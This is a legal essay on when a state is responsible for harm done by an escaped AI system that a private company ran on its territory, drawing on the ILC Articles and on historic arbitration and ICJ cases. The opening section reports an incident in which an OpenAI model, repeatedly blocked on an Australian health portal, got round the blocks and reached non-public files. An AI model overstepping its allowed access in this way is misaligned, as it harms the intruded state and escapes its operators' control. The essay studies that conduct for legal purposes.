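# When a state is responsible for harm done by an escaped or autonomous AI system it hosted

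## Two routes to a state's responsibility for a private AI system

The international law of state responsibility determines when one state has wronged another and what it then owes. Most of the leading cases concern soldiers, officials, rioters and armed bands. Governments now have to apply this law to AI systems that private companies run and that sometimes do things nobody asked them to do.

On 18 June 2026 a research team at the American company OpenAI set an internal model to look up public spending on medicines. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the model ran into repeated blocks on a government portal for health statistics, found a way round them and reached non-public files. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Cory Alpert pointed out in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that there is no suggestion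 Washington ordered the intrusion. OpenAI does not appear to have ordered it either.

The United States could be responsible to Australia for the intrusion in either of two ways. The model's act could count in law as an act of the United States. Or the act could remain private, but the United States could have committed a wrong of its own by failing to prevent the intrusion, stop it or warn Australia. If neither applies, no state is responsible, though the company may still have to pay for the harm.

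The host state is the state on whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction, a company developed, tested or ran the AI system. The injured state is the state whose rights the harm infringed. An escaped AI system is one that acts outside the limits its operator set, even if it never copied itself elsewhere.

### Attribution and breach

The usual starting point is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), known as the ILC Articles. The UN General Assembly set up the Commission, a body of legal experts, to codify and develop international law.

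Under Article 1, a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. Under Article 2, conduct is internationally wrongful if it is attributable to the state and breaches one of the state's international obligations. Conduct means "an action or omission", so a state can commit a wrong by failing to act. The Commission saw no difference in principle between actions and omissions, and said that at least as many cases concerned omissions as positive acts.

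The word "attribution" can be confusing because computer security specialists use it for working out who was behind an attack, whereas here it means treating an act as the state's own under international law. Australia's national position, reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, distinguishes the factual assessment, the legal assessment and the political decision to announce either one. In the Medicare case the factual assessment was unusually easy because the company reported its own model, but that did not settle whether the model's act was legally an act of the United States.

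Article 2 does not mention intent or damage. The Commission explained that a state can commit a wrong without intending harm or causing damage, unless the particular obligation requires damage or a certain state of mind. Australia's deputy prime minister called the accessed information "not particularly sensitive" and stressed that the intrusion was unintended, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Both points matter politically and might reduce what anyone owes, but they would not by themselves defeat a claim.

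Under Article 3, international law alone determines whether a state's act is internationally wrongful, even if domestic law required the act. A host state therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that its law allowed the company to run the test or gave the government no power to inspect the laboratory.

In *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, Zigane argues that the two conditions in Article 2 stay the same when AI is involved, though attribution becomes harder to show. Zigane was writing about armies, but Article 2 also applies to a research tool that gets into a government server.

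### Rules on obligations and rules on responsibility

The ILC Articles contain very little about what states must do, because the Commission deliberately left that out. Roberto Ago, the jurist who gave the project its basic structure, insisted on separating primary rules, which place obligations on states, from secondary rules, which cover what happens when a state breaches an obligation. For example, a primary rule requires states to protect the foreign embassies on their soil. The secondary rules cover whose conduct counts as the state's, what may excuse a breach, and what reparation the state then owes, whether restitution, compensation or satisfaction such as an apology.

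The ILC Articles alone therefore cannot settle whether the United States is responsible to Australia. That also depends on whether the United States owed Australia an obligation covering software that does harm abroad from American companies' computers, and on how much care that obligation required. Strict liability, meaning a duty to compensate without proof of fault or breach, would also have to come from a primary rule. The Commission noted that states must sometimes pay for the consequences of lawful activity, in which case the wrongful act is the failure to pay.

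Primary rules can come from treaties or custom. Treaties bind the states that joined them. Custom, which grows out of a general practice that states accept as law, binds states generally, but its content is harder to determine because nobody wrote it out and signed it. Judgments of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, bind only the parties to the case, as do arbitral awards, but governments and later courts rely heavily on both as evidence of custom. The work of the International Law Commission (ILC) is not binding. The General Assembly took note of the ILC Articles in 2001 and commended them to governments, but states have never turned them into a treaty.

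The ILC Articles have authority because courts and governments treat most of them as a statement of custom. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, says the rules of attribution are customary law, "much of which is reflected" in the Articles. The Commission described its work as both codification and progressive development, so an article may have gone further than existing custom when the Commission wrote it. Scholars' writings carry less weight than the Articles and serve mainly as arguments about what the other sources mean.

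### Why a company's act is not its state's act

International law does not make a state responsible for the conduct of everyone linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation, though the Commission observed that in theory it could. Under such a rule, the United States would be responsible for OpenAI's conduct because the company is incorporated there.

States and courts did not take that approach. The Commission's reasons were that a state should answer only for conduct that engages it as an organisation, and that people who act on their own account should be treated as doing so. The general rule therefore attributes to a state only the conduct of its organs (the persons and bodies that make up its government, at any level) and of others who act under the direction, instigation or control of those organs. The test is also legal rather than causal, so the Medicare intrusion is not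 attributable to the United States merely because it might well never have happened if the country had no AI industry.

For a private company's AI system, then, the injured state has to bring the case under one of a few headings:

- the company was exercising governmental authority that the state's law had given it;
- it was acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control;
- the state afterwards acknowledged and adopted the conduct as its own.

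Courts have disagreed about how much control is enough. A few other grounds cover unusual situations such as insurrections, and the list is exhaustive. The Commission's position is that a state is not responsible for conduct outside the list unless it has given some special undertaking. A government does not meet any of these conditions by licensing AI companies, taxing them and praising their products abroad.

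If attribution succeeds, the intrusion counts as the state's own act, as if an official had broken in, and the only remaining question is whether it breached an obligation. This is the more serious of the two charges, which is one reason it is harder to establish.

Under current law, an AI system can be neither the responsible party nor an organ of the state in its own right. It is not a legal person, owes no obligations under international law, and has nothing with which to make reparation. The ILC Articles concern only the responsibility of states, and the Commission took it as elementary that a state cannot act by itself and that each of its acts must involve an act or omission by a person or group of people.

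Some scholars regard this as less settled than it looks. Jaemin Lee has argued that increasingly autonomous systems may outgrow human control so far that they require legal personhood, and that it would then be problematic to hold an unknowing creator or owner responsible. Lee has also suggested that a system to which a state delegates authority could itself count as an "organ" or "entity". Rohit Gupta replied in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) that the ILC Articles use those words to identify the humans behind the conduct, and that Lee's reading is therefore a proposal for new law.

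Gupta seems right about the text. Gupta also thought the existing rules were sufficient, partly because fully autonomous systems did not yet exist. That reason is weaker now that a model has bypassed a government's blocks without being asked to. Either way, an injured state has to look for people, namely the engineers who gave the model internet access and the officials who did or did not supervise them.

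### The state's own failure

The other route begins with those officials. The wrong is the state's own failure to act, and nobody claims that the AI system acted for the state.

The Commission gives the example of private individuals storming an embassy. Their act is not the host government's act, but the government is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or to regain control of it. The Commission also cited the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which Albania was responsible, regardless of who had laid the mines in its waters, because it knew or must have known of them and warned nobody.

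Article 2 requires that such a failure be attributable to the state. *The Attribution of Omissions* (Schmid and Erceiş, 2023) shows that this requirement is easy to meet, and reports a small dispute about it. Pierre d'Argent and Alexia de Vaucleroy think no rule of attribution is needed, because it is enough to identify the state that had to act and ask whether it did. Samantha Besson objects that this conflates attribution with breach. Schmid and Erceiş keep the two steps separate but hold that attribution always follows from Article 4, the rule on state organs. If a state was bound to regulate and did not, the legislature or ministry that failed to do so is already part of the state.

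Governments have been slower to see this. Schmid and Erceiş read the statements that fifteen states made through a UN expert group on how international law applies in cyberspace. Nine of the states mentioned omissions with reference to the ILC Articles, mostly in passing, while some states presented the duty of care as an alternative framework outside the Articles. Schmid and Erceiş call that view "idiosyncratic and unconvincing", and the commentary on Article 2 supports them. If they are right, an injured state does not need to show that the host state controlled the company.

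Under the due diligence route, the host state must have taken the measures one could reasonably expect of it, given what it knew and could do. This is an obligation of conduct, so a state can meet it even if the harm still occurs. But having some measures in place does not automatically satisfy it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study that NATO's cyber defence centre commissioned, also treats ineffective or insufficient measures as an omission where better ones were feasible.

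The host state's knowledge matters a great deal when an AI system escapes. OpenAI notified Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion, and the prime minister complained loudly about the company's delay. To claim instead that the United States failed to warn it, Australia would need evidence of what American officials knew or should have known, and when. A claim that the United States failed to prevent the intrusion depends less on knowledge of this one event and more on whether officials should have foreseen such events and required precautions from the companies running the tests. Gupta expects states to reply that they did their best, or that nobody could have predicted what an opaque model would do. Gupta thinks this defence will probably succeed, but that a state would at least have to show it had some domestic regulation in place.

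### The company's liability

Domestic law separately decides whether the company itself has to pay or face prosecution. It is often stricter, in that a company usually cannot avoid liability by treating its AI agent as an independent actor, while a state usually can avoid responsibility for a company on that basis. The law firm Mallesons advises that organisations in Australia will often have to answer for what their AI agents do or fail to do, under consumer, contract, privacy and negligence law.

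After the Medicare intrusion, the Australian government first pursued the company's liability. It sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police. In November it accepted a review's recommendations, including one to consider options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). That offence would be a crime under Australian law, separate from any breach of international law by the United States, as host state, for failing to prevent the harm.

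The two kinds of case can proceed at the same time, and the result of one does not determine the result of the other. A conviction of OpenAI in an Australian court would not show that the United States broke any obligation. Even if American law permitted everything OpenAI did, under Article 3 the United States could not rely on that to avoid responsibility.

### More than one possible host state

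A company can have its seat in one country, train or test its model in a second, and run it on rented servers in a third. The host state is therefore not always as obvious as it seems in the Australian case, where the company's seat comes to mind first. Each of the three states can exercise different controls. The state where the company has its seat can regulate it and question its directors. The state where the testing happens can inspect the site, and the state where the servers are located can have them switched off.

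Which state owes the duty to prevent depends on how far that duty extends through computer networks, and states have not agreed on that. More than one state may owe it. The Commission accepted that the same conduct may be attributable to several states at once, with each responsible for its own conduct under its own obligations. If two governments failed to act over the same intrusion, each could be in breach for a different omission.

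## 1872 to 1949: the duty not to let one's territory be used to harm other states

A state's duty to prevent harm from its own territory took shape in disputes over a warship, a smelter and a minefield. The judges did not find in any of these cases that the host government had done the damage itself, so the cases are useful for thinking about a private company's AI system. But each had a special feature that made the injured state's claim easier to establish than it would be today.

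### The Alabama

During the American Civil War, agents of the Confederacy (the breakaway southern states) bought warships in neutral Britain. The Foreign Enlistment Act of 1819 forbade people in Britain to build and fit out foreign warships, but the Confederates used various ruses to get around its wording, according to History.com's *Alabama claims* (2009).

A private yard in Liverpool built one of these ships under the number 290. American diplomats repeatedly warned the British government during construction. The government eventually ordered officials to detain the ship, but too late for them to do so. The ship escaped, took on its weapons near Terceira in the Azores from two vessels from Britain, and became the Confederate cruiser Alabama. It reportedly captured and destroyed seventy American vessels.

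In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, Britain and the United States agreed to submit the American claims to five arbitrators, who would apply three rules. A neutral government had to use "due diligence" to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from fitting out a vessel that it had "reasonable ground to believe" would make war on a friendly power, and to stop such a vessel from leaving. It could not let either side use its ports as a naval base. It also had to use due diligence to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from violating these duties. Britain denied that these rules had been international law during the American Civil War but agreed to be judged by them, according to a history of *The Treaty of Washington*.

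In The London Gazette's *Argument of Her Britannic Majesty's Counsel*, British counsel began their argument on due diligence by insisting that one must first accurately understand the obligation's ground, nature and extent. The point was fair, but Britain had already conceded most of it by signing the treaty.

Charles Francis Adams, the American arbitrator, and three others signed *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims* (1872). The British arbitrator, Sir Alexander Cockburn, refused to sign, although he agreed, for his own reasons, that Britain had failed in its duty in the case of the Alabama itself.

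The arbitrators held that neutral governments must exercise due diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that a warring state would face if they failed in their duties. The care required therefore depended on the danger to the potential victim, not on how much care the government usually took. Here the circumstances called for "all possible solicitude". Britain had warnings and time to act, but took no effective measure until too late. Its pursuit of the Alabama after what the arbitrators called the ship's "escape" achieved nothing. British colonial ports then freely admitted the ship on several occasions, when the authorities should have proceeded against it.

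Britain also argued that its law gave officials too little power to act, a defence that many governments might want to use about AI companies. The arbitrators rejected it, holding that Britain could not justify a failure in due diligence by the "insufficiency of the legal means of action which it possessed". They gave no reasons, but the rule is easy to justify. Britain owed the duty to the United States, while Parliament alone decided what powers British officials had. If weak powers were an excuse, any state could reduce its obligations to other states by legislating less.

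A court at Nassau had acquitted the Oreto, another Liverpool ship, which became the cruiser Florida. The arbitrators held that this acquittal also did not relieve Britain of responsibility under international law. Article 3 of the ILC Articles later stated the general rule that an act can be wrongful under international law even if the state's own law treats it as lawful.

The arbitrators awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold. They refused to add the cost of chasing the cruisers, or the shipowners' prospective earnings, which they thought too uncertain. Britain paid the American secretary of state £3,196,874 in September 1873, according to a history on Project Runeberg.

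The due diligence standard made Britain responsible for only some Confederate ships. The arbitrators unanimously cleared it of responsibility for five other cruisers. The Shenandoah left London as a merchant vessel, the Sea King, and became a cruiser near Madeira. The arbitrators unanimously found no failure by Britain up to that point. By three votes to two, they held Britain responsible only for what the ship did after secretly recruiting men in Melbourne.

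### Trail Smelter

The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company ran a large zinc and lead smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. Sulphur dioxide from the plant drifted into Washington State and damaged trees, soil and crops, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

The company was private, but Canada had accepted responsibility for the damage before the case began, so the case did not turn on when Canada had to answer for the company. In a convention signed at Ottawa in 1935, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for all damage before 1932. The two governments then set up a three-member tribunal to decide what Canada owed for later damage, whether the smelter had to stop causing it, and what controls the smelter should work under. The tribunal wrote that Canada had "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility" for the damage (United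 Nations, *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)*, 1952). The arbitrators therefore did not have to decide whether Canadian officials had been careless.

The arbitrators inspected the valley and the plant, and heard evidence in three cities. In April 1938 they awarded $78,000 for damage since 1932. They thought the data inadequate for a permanent decision about the future, so they put the smelter under a temporary regime and persuaded the governments to extend the deadline.

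In its final award, in March 1941, the tribunal found no new damage, ordered the smelter not to cause any fume damage in Washington State, and imposed controls on its operations. Lawyers mostly remember the award for its broader statement that no state has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, in such a way that fumes injure another state's territory or the people and property in it, if the case is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing.

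The words about permitting the use of territory clearly reach private companies. But the tribunal was applying American law as well as international law, because the convention told it to, and it was writing about fumes. The order to cause no damage at all also looks stricter than the Alabama standard, which only required proper efforts. That makes it tempting to cite Trail Smelter for strict liability. It is weak support for that, since a state that agrees to pay for damage shows little about what it would have owed without the agreement. (States returned to the matter from 1972 onwards, in rules for dangerous industries.)

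The kind of damage also matters. A joint commission of the two countries had reported on the smelter in 1931, and the United Nations summary of its report lists compensation for damage to county property but none for lost taxes, trade or professional income. An AI system that reads confidential files but breaks nothing may cause little harm of the kind these bodies were willing to compensate.

### Corfu Channel

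On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north through the Corfu Channel, between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The destroyer Saumarez struck a mine in Albanian waters off the Bay of Saranda, and the destroyer Volage struck another while towing it. According to Britain, 44 people were killed and 42 injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers entered the same waters against Albania's express wishes and cut 22 moored mines.

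Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines, had connived with whoever did, or had at least known about them. The International Court of Justice considered these arguments in turn in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), its judgment of 9 April on responsibility.

Britain had no evidence that Albania itself laid the mines, and Albania replied that it had no navy to lay them with. The Court did not consider the question further.

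Britain alleged connivance, arguing that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's agreement. Its main witness, former Yugoslav naval officer Karel Kovacic, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two minesweepers in a Yugoslav port, and that the ships left around 18 October and returned a few days after the explosions. The Court held that so grave a charge against a state required more certainty than Britain's evidence provided, and the identity of the minelayers remained unknown.

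Britain still had to prove knowledge. The judges held that a state's control over its territory and waters does not by itself show that it knew, or ought to have known, of an unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But the host state cannot simply answer that it knows nothing. The injured state may ask for an explanation, and the host state may, "up to a certain point", have to give details of how it used its means of information and inquiry.

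The judges then helped Britain in a different way, by recognising that a state's exclusive control within its borders often keeps its victim from getting direct proof. They said the victim should therefore be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Such inferences must leave no room for reasonable doubt, and they carry the most weight when a series of linked facts leads to a single conclusion.

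Albania had watched the channel closely since at least May 1946, when a coastal battery fired towards two British cruisers. Shortly before the explosions, the lookout posts were under orders to report every movement to the officer in charge of coastal defence. After the minesweeping, Albania complained to the UN about the British ships but not about the mines. It also opened no inquiry, whereas Greece had immediately set one up.

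The Court also considered what the lookouts could see. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and experts calculated that the minelayers must have spent at least two hours in the area. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts used a motor ship 27 metres long, without lights, to test whether lookouts would have noticed the minelayers. Observers at the St George's Monastery lookout post heard its engine at 1,800 metres and could still see it at about 1,900. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian government's knowledge.

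Albania's lawyers had already conceded that Albania would be responsible if it had known of the minefield in time to warn the ships, so the parties hardly disputed the duty itself. The Court held that Albania had to notify shipping in general and warn the approaching warships. It based this duty on elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and each state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" in ways that violate the rights of others.

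The Court accepted that Albania might not have had time to notify all states if the minelayers had worked on the last possible night. But a lookout post reported the warships at about 13:00, and the Saumarez hit a mine shortly before 15:00. In those almost two hours, the Albanian authorities did nothing to prevent the explosions. The Court held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, for the explosions and for the resulting damage and deaths.

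A second judgment in December, also titled *The Corfu Channel Case* (International Court of Justice, 1949), set the compensation at £843,947. This comprised £700,087 for the loss of the Saumarez, £93,812 for the damage to the Volage, and £50,048 for pensions, medical treatment and other costs of the deaths and injuries. Two Dutch naval experts had valued the Saumarez at £716,780, but the Court could not award more than Britain had claimed. Albania disputed the Court's power to set a sum and did not attend the hearing. Three months later, a British minister told Parliament that the government still had to discuss payment with Albania, according to Hansard (1950).

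Several judges thought the evidence too weak to infer that Albania knew of the minelaying. Judge Zoričić noted that the Court knew neither the date of the minelaying nor the weather, and that Albania's new government had no diplomatic experience, so its odd behaviour proved little. Judge Badawi Pasha objected that Britain's evidence of knowledge was mostly the same evidence the Court had found insufficient to prove connivance (*Dissenting opinion by Judge Badawi Pasha*, 1949). Judge Krylov doubted that indirect evidence could establish one state's responsibility to another (*Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov*).

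Badawi Pasha's objection is the best of these, but I think it is too hasty. The test with the motor ship provides little evidence about a secret deal between two governments, but a lot about what a lookout would have noticed.

### What carries over to AI systems

The easiest principle to apply to AI is that a host government keeps its own duties even when a private party causes the harm. It applied to a Liverpool shipbuilder, a smelting company and an unknown minelayer, and it also applies to a company whose model gets into a foreign server. The Alabama ruling that weak legal powers do not excuse a lack of due diligence applies too, though the injured state would still have to show that the host state owed a duty of care.

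Proof is harder because, in a case like the Medicare intrusion, the logs, the test settings and any messages between the company and officials would mostly be in the host state. Under Corfu Channel, the injured state could build its case from indirect evidence, such as a law requiring companies to report incidents, a government evaluation of the same model, or official silence afterwards. It might also copy the experiment with the motor ship by running the model again in the same set-up to see whether the government's monitoring would have detected it.

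But the lookouts at Saranda worked for Albania, whereas the people best placed to notice an AI system misbehaving usually work for a company. The government does not automatically know what they know, so the injured state must also connect the company's knowledge to the government's.

Albania lost partly because it had watched the channel so closely. A government that inspects AI laboratories thoroughly likewise creates better evidence against itself than one that never inspects them, which gives governments a reason not to look. Badawi Pasha objected that a state's own conduct could not enlarge its duty of supervision. Alvarez (1949), in *Individual Opinion by Judge Alvarez*, would have removed most of the advantage of not looking. In his view, a state counts as having known, or as having had a duty to know, of harmful acts wherever it has local authorities, and it must prove any claim of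 ignorance. But he wrote only for himself, and the majority refused to shift the burden of proof merely because a state controls its territory.

The injured state also may not enter another state's territory without consent to collect evidence. Britain defended its minesweeping partly by arguing that the mines might otherwise disappear before a court could see them. The International Court of Justice unanimously held that the operation violated Albania's sovereignty, though it accepted Albania's failures as extenuating circumstances and treated its declaration of the violation as sufficient satisfaction. A government that broke into a foreign company's servers to save the logs would have to show how its case differed from Britain's.

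The duty to warn is easy to meet for a minefield, because it stays in one place. An escaped AI system may be running in several countries, and officials who learn of it may not know whom it will affect next. The Alabama is a closer comparison, because the ship moved and the arbitrators also considered how British ports later treated it. By analogy, a state might be at fault if its data centres kept running a system after officials had learned what it was doing. Whether the duty covers harm done through computer networks at all is a separate dispute, which states took up much later.

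The analogy is also limited because a treaty fixed Britain's standard of care. No comparable treaty required later tribunals to measure diligence in exact proportion to the victim's risk. Alvarez cited a different measure, from a Hague convention of 1907, under which a state need not exercise more vigilance than its means allow. Both measures require a lot of care from a rich country with large AI companies. They may require different levels of care from a small country that rents out server space, where the risk to others may be large and the government may have little ability to detect it.

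### Knowledge of the system or of the general danger

Corfu Channel is of little help to an injured state if officials knew that advanced models sometimes get round restrictions but knew nothing about the model that caused the harm. The Court found that Albania knew of the particular minefield, and it made the duty to notify shipping depend on Albania having learned of the minefield in time. British counsel had also formally accepted that Albania was not responsible without knowledge, as Badawi Pasha recorded. The majority therefore did not decide whether Albania would have been responsible if it had been ignorant through carelessness.

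The dissenters who addressed this duty disagreed about it. Badawi Pasha denied that states had any general duty of vigilance along their coasts, and said that international law did not recognise responsibility based on risk alone. Judge Winiarski, in a dissent published with the judgment (International Court of Justice, 1949), accepted that a state could be responsible for omissions as well as acts. He cited a League of Nations committee of jurists, which had asked whether a state had neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent crimes on its territory.

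The Alabama rules required only "reasonable ground to believe", not knowledge, but the belief had to concern a particular vessel. By the time the Shenandoah left London in 1864, the Alabama had already gone to sea and been sunk, and British ministers knew that Confederate agents were acquiring ships in Britain. The arbitrators nevertheless found no failure in letting the Shenandoah go. They did not elaborate, but the most likely explanation is that nothing about this ship had given officials enough reason to stop it. The general danger raised the level of care that Britain owed, but did not make it responsible for every ship that escaped.

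Trail Smelter does not help to separate the two kinds of knowledge, because everyone knew which plant the fumes came from.

Under these cases, a claim that the host state failed to warn requires that the state knew of the particular system or intrusion. A claim that it failed to take precautions can start from the general danger, but that rests mainly on a standard that two states wrote for one dispute.

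Many real cases will probably fall in between. A company might tell its government that a model had bypassed access controls during testing, and the government might let the tests continue with an open internet connection. The officials would not know of any intrusion abroad, but their position would still be much closer to that of the ministers who received American warnings about number 290 than to that of the ministers who let the Sea King leave London. The same reasoning would apply to a second intrusion by the model that entered the Australian portal, if American officials knew about the first and had time to act.

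## 1980 to 2001: when private conduct counts as the state's own

A host state that knows about harmful private conduct and does nothing may be responsible for its own failure to act. If its leaders approve the conduct and decide to keep it going, the conduct itself can become an act of the state. This distinction comes from the International Court of Justice's *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980), the judgment on the American hostages in Tehran. Over the next two decades, judges and the International Law Commission worked out other ways a private act can count as a state's own.

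### The embassy in Tehran

On 4 November 1979, militants attacked the United States embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The attackers needed about three hours to overrun the building, and no police, soldiers or officials tried to stop them. The next day, militants attacked the American consulates in Tabriz and Shiraz.

The Court first considered whether the attack itself was attributable to Iran ("imputable", in its wording). The militants had no official status, so the answer depended on whether a competent state organ had charged them with that specific operation. The closest thing to an order was a message of 1 November in which Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's religious leader, called on students to expand their attacks on the United States and Israel. The Court thought this too general to authorise the seizure of an embassy, and the militants themselves reportedly claimed credit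 for the plan. Khomeini reportedly telephoned his congratulations that evening, but this did not change the fact that the attack had been independent of the state.

By the same reasoning, a president who tells AI companies to do whatever it takes to beat a rival country has not ordered any of them to break into that country's servers.

Iran was nevertheless responsible for its own inaction. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations required it to take "all appropriate steps" to protect the embassy, and it took none. The Court contrasted this with three other occasions when the Iranian authorities had acted. In February 1979, Revolutionary Guards sent by the government quickly freed the ambassador and his staff after an earlier attack. Three days before the seizure, police protected the embassy from a large crowd. Shortly after the seizure, the authorities promptly removed militants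 who had invaded the Iraqi consulate in Kermanshah. The Court concluded that Iran had completely failed to meet its obligations, although it knew what they were, knew from the embassy's calls for help that it had to act, and had the means to do so.

An injured state could use the same kind of comparison in an AI case. If a government once got a company to shut down a misbehaving model within hours, it would struggle to argue in a later incident that it had no means to intervene.

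The militants' legal position changed over the following two weeks. On 5 November, Iran's foreign minister announced that their action had the "endorsement and support of the government". Khomeini forbade officials to meet the American envoys. On 17 November he decreed that the hostages would stay where they were until the United States handed over the former Shah for trial and returned his property to Iran. Other Iranian authorities complied.

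The Court held that the continuing occupation became an act of Iran because Khomeini and other state organs approved it and decided to prolong it. The militants had become agents of the state. Iran's breaches were now even more serious than its earlier failure to protect the embassy, because in law Iran itself was holding the diplomats.

### The contras and the two tests of control

Iran became involved after the event. In the Nicaragua case, the United States had supported the people who caused the harm for years, and the judges had to decide how much support was enough to attribute their conduct to the United States.

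During the 1980s the United States backed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. In its 1986 judgment on that support, *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the International Court of Justice found that the American authorities had "largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organized" a contra force called the FDN. They also supplied intelligence and aircraft, and planned a number of operations with the contras, or at least worked closely with them on the plans. Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader, stated that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) chose or approved the group's leaders, and that it told the FDN not to destroy farms and crops in 1983 but to destroy them in 1984.

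Nicaragua argued that the contras had no real autonomy, so all their acts, including the killing and kidnapping of civilians, should count as American acts. The Court therefore considered whether the contras depended on the United States so heavily, and were so far under its control, that they should count legally as an American state organ.

A congressional committee had called the contras an "independent force" that the United States could control only by stopping its aid. The Court saw this as a sign of potential control too, because a donor could control a force that could not do without its aid. But the judges did not have enough evidence that the United States had actually exercised that control. The contras had also kept fighting after American military aid lapsed in October 1984.

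Particular abuses could still be attributed to the United States, but only if it had "effective control of the military or paramilitary operations" in which they took place, according to the passage of the judgment reproduced in the International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook. Financing and training the contras, selecting their targets and even planning their operation as a whole did not amount to effective control, since the contras could well have committed the abuses without American control. The United States was responsible for its own support of the contras, but was responsible for what the contras did only in certain individual instances.

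For the same reason, a subsidy to an AI company would not make the conduct of the company's model the state's own. Nicaragua had argued that every contra offensive followed new American funding, so the United States must have determined the timing. The Court accepted that an offensive might have to wait for the funds, but not that each payment was meant to set off a particular offensive. A company might likewise be able to train a large model only because of a public grant or cheap access to a state's computers. The grant would be a cause of whatever the model later did, but the government would not have controlled what it did.

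In 1999 the Appeals Chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a looser view in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial for war crimes. It had to decide whether the fighting in Bosnia was an international armed conflict, which depended on the Yugoslav government's ties to the Bosnian Serb forces. In the passage quoted by the International Law Commission, the Chamber did not see why the law should require a high threshold of control "in each and every circumstance". It held that overall control was enough, meaning that the state had to do more than finance and equip the forces and also help plan and supervise their military operations, but did not have to direct each one.

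The Commission did not treat Tadić as a replacement for the Nicaragua test. It pointed out that the tribunal tries individuals and had been deciding which rules of war applied, not whether a state was responsible. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, read the Commission's commentary as adopting effective control. That is broadly right, though the Commission also left the degree of control to be assessed in each case. The International Court of Justice kept the effective control test when it had to choose between the two in 2007.

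Suppose a defence ministry pays for an AI company's security research, approves the yearly research plan and sends officials to the company's review meetings. During one test, the company's model gets into a hospital network abroad. Under the overall control standard, the injured state could argue that the ministry helped plan and supervise the work, but it would first have to show that a standard designed for armed forces applies to a company. Under the effective control standard, it would have to show that officials directed or controlled the test in which the intrusion happened, and minutes of the review meetings would probably not be enough to prove that.

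### Article 4: state organs

By 2001 the Commission had arranged the grounds for attribution into a set of articles. The simplest is Article 4, under which the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whether the organ makes laws, carries them out or judges cases, and whether it is a ministry or a village council.

This matters in federal countries, where regional governments may do much of the regulating. When Germany tried to stop the execution of Walter LaGrand in Arizona, the International Court of Justice held that Arizona's governor had to comply with the international commitments of the United States. The Commission notes that a federal state is responsible for its units even if its constitution gives the central government no power over them. If California had the main power to inspect an AI laboratory and neglected to use it, the United States could not defend itself by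 arguing that the federal government had no authority over the inspections.

A state organ's acts also count as the state's own when they are commercial. A ministry's purchase of an AI system is an act of the state, and so is the informal guidance that officials give to companies. In both cases the state's act is only what the officials did, and the company's later conduct is a separate matter.

Domestic law usually determines which bodies are state organs, but a government cannot escape responsibility by denying that status to a body that in fact acts as one. An AI company would be an organ if the law made it part of the government, like a laboratory inside a defence ministry. It might also be one if it depended on the state as completely as Nicaragua said the contras depended on the United States. A company could be that dependent if it relied entirely on public money and public computing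 power and government officials ran its research in practice, but one with its own investors, customers and management is nowhere near that point.

### Article 5: bodies with governmental powers

Governments sometimes hand public functions to outside bodies, including private companies. Under Article 5, such a body's conduct counts as the state's own if the state's law has empowered the body to exercise "elements of the governmental authority" and the body was using that authority at the time. The Commission cites security firms that guard prisoners and airlines that carry out immigration checks. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets.

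The injured state does not have to prove control here. Even if the body has complete discretion over how it uses its powers, its acts are still the state's because the state chose to delegate those powers.

"Governmental authority" has no precise definition, and what counts varies between societies. The Commission looks at the content of a body's powers, how the law conferred them, their purpose, and how far the body must account to the government for using them. An AI company would probably qualify if a statute let its system decide visa applications or freeze suspected criminals' bank accounts. If the system wrongly froze a foreign embassy's account, the state could not treat this as a private mistake. But if the same company's research model broke into a foreign database during a test, that would be private conduct, like a railway company selling tickets.

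Licences do not meet this test, even though they are the most obvious legal link between a government and an AI company. The law must specifically authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority, and the Commission says that permitting an activity as part of the general regulation of the community is not enough. A licence to train or release a model only allows a private business to go ahead, even if it has many conditions and inspectors visit often. The conditions may help show what care the government could have required, but that is relevant to a separate claim about due diligence.

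A law on "hacking back" would be a harder case. If it let all companies use AI agents against computers attacking them, it would resemble the general rights of self-help and self-defence that the Commission excludes from Article 5. If it instead appointed one company to disable criminal servers on the public's behalf, the company would be doing police work, and Article 5 would very likely apply.

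### Article 7: organs that exceed their authority

Under Article 7, when a state organ or a body with governmental powers acts in its official capacity, its conduct is the state's act even if the organ or body exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions.

The leading example is the Caire case, in which two Mexican officers tried and failed to extort money from a French national in Mexico, then took him to the local barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means which that status gave them. Mexico would have been responsible even if their superiors had countermanded an order.

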